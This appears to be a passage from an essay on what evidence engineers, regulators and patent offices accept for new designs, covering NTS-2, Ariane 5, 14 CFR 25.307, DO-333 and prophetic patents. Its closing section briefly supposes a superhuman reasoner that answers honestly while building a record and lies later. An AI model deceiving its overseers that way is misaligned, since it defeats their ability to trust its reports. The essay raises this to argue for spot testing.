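The project also tested only one design because enriched uranium was scarce. Testing the gun-type bomb would have used up nearly the whole supply, whereas more plutonium was expected soon. In the earlier inequality, *pL* < *c*, the gun-type design had both a lower chance of failure *p* and a much higher burden of testing *c*. Its single success is weak evidence of how small *p* was, because even a bomb with a one-in-five chance of failing would usually have worked.

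### A satellite clock with a switch

NTS-2, an American satellite launched on 23 June 1977, was a forerunner of the Global Positioning System (GPS). A GPS receiver works out its position from the arrival times of radio signals, so the satellites need extremely accurate clocks. Einstein's theories predict that, compared with a clock on the ground, a clock in NTS-2's orbit gains about 46 microseconds a day because gravity is weaker there and loses about 7 because of its speed.

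The physicist Neil Ashby later wrote that people disagreed about the size of the correction and even about whether it should be positive or negative, and that some doubted that it was needed at all. The engineers therefore included a circuit that could correct the clock's rate, but left it switched off at launch. They measured the uncorrected clock for about 20 days:

| | Parts in 10^12 | Microseconds gained per day |
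|---|---:|---:|
| Predicted | 446.5 | 38.6 |
| Measured | 442.5 | 38.2 |

The prediction was right to within 1%, and the controllers switched on the correction. Without a correction, the timing error would have grown each day by the time light takes to travel about 11 km.

The If Anyone Builds It supplement describes the arrangement as two clocks, only one of which used Einstein's theory, and calls this a strange choice because the theory was already so well confirmed. The choice is less strange if the engineers were unsure that they had applied the theory correctly. If they had permanently built in a correction with the wrong sign, the clock would have gained about 77 microseconds a day, twice as much as with no correction. A designer can be almost certain of a theory and still have good reason to check a calculation based on it, especially when a switch makes the check easy.

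The remaining difference was within the clock's accuracy, but it was large enough to matter for navigation. Four parts in 10^12 add up to about 0.35 microseconds a day, and light travels about 100 m in 0.35 microseconds. Relativity could not predict that particular clock's error. GPS satellites now have the correction for relativity built in before launch, but ground stations still monitor each clock and send it updates.

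### Margins and tested parts

The uranium bomb and the satellite correction both relied on well-understood physics. Each had only a few important unknown numbers, and the designers either measured them in advance or left room to adjust afterwards. Most designs involve many more unknowns, and designers commonly deal with them by leaving a wide margin.

Suppose an engineer can predict a beam's strength with a standard error of 10%, and the errors follow a bell curve. If the predicted strength is only 1.1 times the load, the beam has about an 18% chance of being too weak. At 1.25 times the load the chance is about 2%, and at 1.5 times it is about 0.04%. A wide margin lets the engineer rely on a rough calculation. Rocket makers often must use safety factors of only about 1.25 to 1.4, because extra weight reduces what the rocket can carry. This is probably one reason why new rockets fail more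 often than new bridges.

A new design is also less likely to fail if some of its parts have worked before. Cross and Vesely counted 15 failures in 151 flights, or about 10%, among the first two flights of new American rockets from experienced makers. They treated an existing rocket with a new engine or upper stage as new, which partly explains why this is lower than the FAA's 28% for experienced makers. For an imaginary new rocket, they estimated a 13.4% chance of failure on the first flight, falling to 9% if the solid motors, the upper-stage engines and some of the steering equipment had already flown successfully on other rockets.

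In a similar example, the FAA's draft guidance divides the first two flights of new rockets from new operators into three groups, according to whether the operator had built a rocket before and whether the engine was new. The riskiest group had 10 failures in 14 flights, while the other two together had 9 in 53.

But a part's good record applies only to conditions like those in which it has already worked. The first Ariane 5 went off course and broke up about 40 seconds after launch in 1996. Its guidance system used software that had worked well on Ariane 4. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed faster, and a number related to that speed became too large for the 16 bits the program had reserved for it. The inquiry board found that nobody had tested the guidance unit with Ariane 5's planned flight path, and that such a test would have exposed the fault. An engineer could also have found the fault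 without a test, by comparing the speeds in the flight plan with the largest number the program could store.

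## What engineers, regulators and patent offices accept as evidence

Organizations that approve designs usually have written rules about when a calculation can replace a test, and these rules vary widely. An aircraft maker may have to bend a full-size wing until it breaks, while an inventor can patent a drug that nobody has made. The rules show what evidence people have been willing to rely on, often with lives at stake, but they cannot establish what a perfect reasoner could know.

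### NASA's four methods

NASA's *Product Verification*, a chapter of the agency's guide to systems engineering, lists four ways to verify that a product meets its requirements:

- *Test*: use the product or a prototype under controlled conditions and collect detailed measurements.
- *Demonstration*: show that the product does what it should, without detailed measurements. A pilot in a cockpit mock-up can demonstrate that every control is within reach.
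- *Inspection*: look at the product. An inspector can check that a safety pin has a red flag with the right words on it.
- *Analysis*: predict by calculation whether the design will meet the requirement. This includes simulation and arguments from similarity to an earlier product.

Engineers generally use analysis when they have no prototype or finished product. An earlier edition of NASA's guide listed four conditions for using analysis instead of a test: a rigorous and accurate analysis is possible, testing is not feasible or costs too much, no similar product has already qualified, and inspection is not enough. The guide joined these with "and/or", so it is unclear how many must hold. The accuracy condition is the difficult one, because engineers have to know that the analysis is accurate, and they often find out by comparing their models with test results.

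NASA's *Structural Design and Test Factors of Safety for Spaceflight Hardware* (2022) requires metal structures to be able to carry at least 1.4 times the largest expected load. This multiple is called the *factor of safety*. Engineers normally test a separate copy of the structure to that level. They can also test the structure that will fly, but only to 1.2 times the expected load, to avoid damaging it.

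The standard has a "no-test" option for metal structures. A project that wants to use it has to convince a designated technical authority, and generally has to adopt a larger factor of safety, though this is not enough by itself. NASA gives three examples of acceptable reasons:

- The structure is simple, the forces in it are easy to trace, and engineers are confident about the loads.
- It closely resembles an earlier structure that passed its tests, and those tests agreed with the calculations.
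- Engineers have tested the parts that are hard to analyze, and the results agree with their model.

Two of these reasons depend on earlier tests of the structure's parts or of similar structures. Even the simple structure needs a material whose strength somebody has measured.

Engineers can skip a test on some glass parts if they design them with a larger factor of safety. An unpressurized lens on a robotic spacecraft needs a factor of 3 if engineers also test it to 1.2 times the expected load, and 5 if they rely on analysis alone. If launch will put a stress of 2 megapascals on the lens, its makers can design it to withstand 6 megapascals and test it at 2.4, or design it for 10 and skip the test. The standard has no analysis-only option for pressurized glass or for ceramics.

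It also requires a pressure test of every crew module and propellant tank. These tests check the workmanship as well as the design, and nobody can tell from the plans whether a particular weld has a crack.

### The rule for aircraft structures

In the United States, 14 CFR 25.307, *Proof of structure*, requires the maker of a large airplane to show that its structure can carry two loads. The *limit load* is the greatest load expected in service, and it must not cause harmful permanent bending or stretching. The *ultimate load* is normally 1.5 times the limit load, and it must not break the structure. The maker may rely on calculation only for the kind of structure for which "experience has shown this method to be reliable", and must run tests for anything else.

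According to the FAA's *Proof of Structure* (2014), which explains how to comply, the basic intent of this rule has not changed since the early 1940s. The guidance divides structures into three classes:

| Class | Compared with earlier designs | Usual evidence |
|---|---|---|
| New | Significantly different layout or materials, or behavior that analysis does not predict well | Analysis and new strength tests |
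| Similar new | Similar or comparable to a tested design | Analysis, earlier tests and a few new ones |
| Derivative | Nearly identical to tested designs | Analysis and earlier tests |

Standard formulas are accepted as reliable for aircraft structures in which it is clear what carries the load, but computer models of complicated modern structures are accepted only after full-scale tests have confirmed them. The original airplane's tests may be enough for a heavier version if the maker thickens some parts and enlarges some fasteners but keeps the same materials and general layout. The maker may need new tests if it changes the rib spacing and has to revise the computer model extensively.

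The FAA also expects the manufacturer to investigate when a test result differs from the prediction, even if the structure survives. The test is largely a check on the analysis, because the manufacturer will use the same model for many other loads that nobody tests. A panel that stretches by 15 mm instead of the predicted 10 mm may still hold, but the model may be wrong about those other loads too.

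Airbus broke a test wing of its A380 airliner in 2006. The wing failed at about 1.45 times the limit load, just short of the required 1.5, and Airbus added about 30 kg of material to strengthen it. Predicting the strength of such a large new wing to within about 3% is impressive, but the prediction was too high, which is more dangerous than being too low.

### Why novelty is the dividing line

An inspector can check fairly easily that a calculation is correct, but it is much harder to check that it includes every way the structure could fail. Tests of similar structures are evidence about both, because a neglected cause of failure would probably have broken some of them. But in a new design, something that hardly mattered in earlier structures may become the main danger.

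The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State collapsed in 1940 in a wind of about 68 km/h, although its designers had calculated that it would withstand the steady pressure of much stronger winds. The deck was unusually narrow and flexible for its length, and the wind made it twist back and forth until it broke. A larger factor of safety against steady pressure might not have saved it. However, wind had wrecked several flexible suspension bridges in the 19th century, so someone who knew that history might have foreseen the problem without a test.

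Safety factors come from experience too. A NASA presentation warns that engineers know less about the right factors for new technologies such as 3D-printed parts, so existing factors may be too low. Aerospace America, a trade magazine, describes a similar problem in replacing flight tests with computer models. For many of the conditions that interest regulators, the models are not accurate enough, and nobody knows how large their errors are, so engineers can't tell how much margin to add to allow for them.

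The maker of a wholly new structure cannot get approval by analysis alone, however good, because the experience the rule requires does not exist yet. The maker can reduce the novelty by using familiar joints and materials, and can test unfamiliar details as small samples before building the whole structure. But the FAA also counts a structure as new if its arrangement or load paths are new, even when all its parts are familiar.

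### Proofs in place of software tests

DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, came out in late 2011 with a supplement, DO-333, that lets formal proofs replace some tests. *Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy and Ledinot, 2013) describes how Airbus uses such proofs on parts of the software for the A380, the A350 and a military transport. Airbus began using them before the new standard existed, with special permission from the authorities. The trade magazine Military Embedded Systems dates their use on the A380 to 2002.

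The proofs replace *unit tests*, which try out one small piece of a program at a time. Take a function that receives a requested rudder angle, which could be any of 2^32 whole numbers, and limits it to between −30 and 30 degrees. An engineer first writes down exactly what it must do:

- If the request is between −30 and 30, return it unchanged.
- If it is above 30, return 30.
- If it is below −30, return −30.

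The engineer then writes the function and gives both texts to a program that tries to prove they agree. A unit test might try −31, −30, 0, 30 and 31, whereas the proof covers all 4.3 billion possible requests.

*Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context* (Brown, Delseny and colleagues), written while the supplement was still a draft, explains that the analysis must be *sound*, meaning that it never reports a property as true when it might be false. A heuristic argument or an expert's opinion would not qualify.

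When engineers rely on tests, they also have to check that the tests exercised the program's code thoroughly. Code that never ran may reveal a missing test, a missing requirement or code that serves no purpose. A proof does not run any code, so DO-333 replaces this check with four others:

- The proof covers each requirement completely, and somebody has verified its assumptions, such as the range of values a sensor can send.
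- The requirements specify an output for every possible input. If the engineer had forgotten requests above 30, this check would show it.
- Each output depends only on the data that it should depend on.
- The program contains no code without a purpose. People have to check this themselves because, for reasons related to Rice's theorem, a tool that never missed such code would raise too many false alarms to be useful.

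Airbus still tests whether the pieces work together, because it writes its higher-level requirements in ordinary language. It also tests timing and hardware-dependent behavior, and it analyzes the compiler's output to make sure that what it proved about the source code also holds for the machine code. Brown and colleagues expected that testing the finished program would always be mandatory. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Formal Methods Objectives for Executable Object Code* (2020) confirms that using proofs does not change what a maker has to establish about the finished program.

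Engineers at Dassault, which makes business jets, argued informally from their design rules that no input, normal or abnormal, could violate certain assumptions inside the flight-control software. They had decided that testing this would be expensive and inconclusive. Moy and Ledinot report that Dassault later experimented with proving the same assumptions, which saved about a month of one person's work for each new version.

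Novelty matters less for software than for wings. A proof about a new program can count even if the program doesn't resemble an old one, because people wrote and published the rules of the programming language. However, proving that a program meets its requirements doesn't show that the requirements are safe. According to Moy and Ledinot, nobody died because aircraft software failed to implement its requirements between 1992, when the previous version of the standard appeared, and 2013. But two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after software that worked as its designers had specified relied on a single faulty sensor and repeatedly pushed their noses down.

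### Patents on things nobody has built

A patent gives an inventor exclusive rights for a limited time in return for a public explanation of how to make and use the invention. It does not certify that the invention is safe or works well, and a company that patents a drug still has to test it on patients before selling it. A patent examiner's mistake usually does much less harm than the failure of an aircraft wing, so patent offices can reasonably demand less evidence.

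American inventors can file for a patent without building anything. The application only has to explain the invention well enough for a skilled person to find it credible and carry it out. It can include experiments that nobody has performed, which lawyers call *prophetic examples*, as long as it does not describe them in the past tense. *Science Fiction* (Freilich and Ouellette, 2019) quotes an example from a patent that seems to be hypothetical because it is written in the present tense. A 46-year-old woman with arthritis receives an injection of botulinum toxin, her pain eases within a week, and the relief lasts for two to six months.

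Freilich (2019), in *Prophetic Patents*, used verb tense to count prophetic examples, which describe imaginary experiments, in about 2.2 million American patents and applications in chemistry and biology. At least 17% of the 12.3 million examples were prophetic. That comes to about two million, though some appear both in an application and in the resulting patent. At least 24% of the patents with examples had a prophetic one.

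Patent lawyers told Freilich and Ouellette that they use prophetic examples to cover variations the inventor hasn't had the time or money to test. If an inventor has made one protein, for example, the patent may predict that several slightly different versions will work too. Many scientists do not know about the tense rule. Freilich looked at 100 patents that contained only prophetic examples and had been cited in scientific publications for a specific claim. In 99 cases, the citation did not make clear that the result was a prediction.

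Checking a random sample of these two million predictions would reveal a lot about how well experts can foresee results. Freilich has only indirect evidence, such as how often owners abandon patents with prophetic examples. One patent predicts that a man's pancreatic tumor will shrink after he takes a plant extract for three years, although real experiments had found the extract to be extremely toxic. Patent office approval is weak evidence that an invention works.

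Patent offices in Europe, Canada, Japan and China are more skeptical of prophetic examples. Inf'OGM, a French group that monitors biotechnology, describes a case about a method of producing antibodies. The European Patent Office accepted that a single hypothetical example could be enough in principle, but revoked the patent because its owner could not show that this one was enough.

Under its manual for examiners, the American patent office does not ordinarily require a model to show that a device works, except in cases involving perpetual motion. In 1979, Joseph Newman applied for a patent on a machine that he said produced more energy than it used. The office refused, Newman sued, and in 1986 the National Bureau of Standards tested the machine for the court. The machine produced less energy than it used under every condition tested, and Newman lost his appeal in 1989.

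The conservation of energy already gave the examiner an excellent argument against the machine. A working model would have been a reason to think that the argument was missing something. How much evidence is needed therefore depends on how well a claim fits what people already know. An examiner presumes that an ordinary invention works unless they have a reason to doubt it, and a claim to break a well-tested law is a very strong reason.

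### Exploratory engineering

Some designs cannot be tested yet because nobody has the tools to build them. K. Eric Drexler, an American engineer who popularized the idea of nanotechnology, calls the study of such designs *exploratory engineering*. His 1992 book *Nanosystems* analyzes machines with parts made to atomic precision. Because the aim is to show the minimum that future technology could achieve, an exploratory engineer can choose an inefficient design that is easy to analyze, rely only on established physics, and leave large safety margins.

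Drexler's favorite precedent is Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian schoolteacher who argued in 1903 that rockets burning liquid fuel could reach space. His equation says that to gain a speed *v*, a rocket with exhaust speed *u* must start out *e*^(*v*/*u*) times as heavy as it ends up. For a gain of 8 km/s and an exhaust speed of 4 km/s, the ratio is *e*², or about 7.4. Real rockets need a higher ratio because of gravity and air resistance, but Tsiolkovsky was right that they could reach space, and he argued it 54 years before the first satellite. But he had not verified any particular rocket, and most new companies' first rockets still fail.

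A margin calculation is simple. Suppose a part needs a strength of at least 1, and the designer can estimate strength only to within a factor of 3. The true strength could be as low as a third of the estimate, so the designer aims for an estimated strength of at least 3. If the load could also be twice as large as expected, the designer aims for at least 6.

This works only if the error cannot exceed a factor of 3. If 3 is the typical error (one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale), a part designed to allow for a factor of 3 has about a 16% chance of being too weak.

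Margins can also fail when a quantity can be too large as well as too small. Suppose a gripper needs a strength of at least 1 to hold a molecule but cannot let go if its strength is above 5. With the same factor-of-three uncertainty in the estimated strength *S*, the designer needs *S*/3 ≥ 1 and 3*S* ≤ 5. *S* must then be at least 3 and at most 1.67, which is impossible. For any design to be safe, the acceptable range would have to extend from 1 to at least 9.

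Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, argued in *Scientific American* in 2001 that a machine that builds things atom by atom would need several tiny "fingers" to control all the atoms around each reaction. He said the fingers would be too fat to fit, because they would be made of atoms themselves, and too sticky to release the atoms they carried.

Drexler replied, most prominently in a 2003 exchange in *Chemical & Engineering News*, that he had never proposed such fingers. In his designs, a machine brings reactive molecules together in the right position, and they react through ordinary chemistry. He pointed out that ribosomes, which build the proteins in living cells, assemble complicated molecules without fingers. Smalley answered that biological machinery needs water and cannot make materials like steel or crystalline silicon, and he asked what chemistry would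 replace it. Drexler said that mechanically positioned reactions need neither water nor enzymes.

Smalley's claim about stickiness was too general. In 1999, Wilson Ho and Hyojune Lee had used a microscope tip to pick up a carbon monoxide molecule and bond it to a chosen iron atom. A designer can also look for reactions in which the atom binds much more tightly to the workpiece than to the tool. Suppose a calculation puts the difference at 0.7 electronvolts, with an error of at most 0.2. Even if the true difference is only 0.5, the atom would stay on the tool only about four times in a billion at equilibrium at room temperature. The difference now has to exceed a single threshold rather than fall within a narrow range, so a margin can again cover the calculation's error.

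But this covers only one way to fail. The atom might also attach to the wrong place, or the surface might rearrange. Smalley had a stronger case when he asked for specific reactions, because someone can argue that some suitable chemistry exists without knowing which reaction to use.

In its 2006 report *A Matter of Size*, a committee of the US National Research Council considered Drexler's proposals for molecular manufacturing. It did not say that the machines were impossible, but it concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict the speeds, error rates and efficiency they would achieve. It recommended funding researchers who could link the theory to experimental demonstrations, and so treated exploratory engineering as a reason to do experiments rather than a substitute for them.

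### What a superhuman reasoner would have to supply

Suppose a superhuman reasoner reads the plans for a new design and says only that it will work. To satisfy these standards, it would have to add the following:

| Standard | What the reasoner would have to add |
|---|---|
| NASA's no-test option | An analysis and a good reason to trust it, such as a simple design or tests of similar structures |
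| 14 CFR 25.307 | An analysis by a method that has proved reliable for similar structures, or new tests |
| DO-333 | A sound formal proof with verified assumptions, and tests of the finished program |
| US patent law | Instructions that a skilled person would find credible |
| Exploratory engineering | A calculation that others can check, with margins for its errors |

A patent is by far the easiest approval to get, but it is also the weakest evidence that the design works. For software, the reasoner could supply a proof that a machine can check, so nobody would have to trust its reasoning. A good track record would not exempt the reasoner from supplying one, because DO-333 requires soundness, not just a low error rate.

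A track record could count for more under the aircraft rule, which already bases acceptance of a method of analysis on experience with it. A regulator could in principle treat the reasoner as such a method. But a record of simple yes-or-no verdicts would have to be very long. The regulator would need about 300 verdicts, all correct, to be confident that the error rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 to be confident that it is below 0.1%. Manufacturers introduce only a few new airliners per decade.

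Numerical predictions about smaller parts would provide evidence faster. Suppose the reasoner predicts the breaking loads of 200 different panels before anyone tests them, and its errors have a standard deviation of 2%. If it then predicts that a new panel will break at 1.65 times the limit load, the required 1.5 is about 4.5 standard deviations lower. That margin would protect well against ordinary errors, but less well against rare blunders. A reasoner that badly misjudges one panel in 100 still has a 13% chance of predicting all 200 without a blunder.

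The panels would also have to include many designs that were new when the reasoner judged them. Success with many different kinds of new design would be evidence that the reasoner can handle novelty in general, while even a perfect record on familiar designs would be little evidence of that. Somebody else should choose the designs, so that the reasoner cannot pick easy ones. If the reasoner has an interest in the outcome, the regulator should also keep testing some designs without warning, because the reasoner could answer honestly while building up its record and lie later.

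Even if a reasoner judged every plan correctly, each propellant tank would still need a pressure test, because the plans do not show the quality of its welds.
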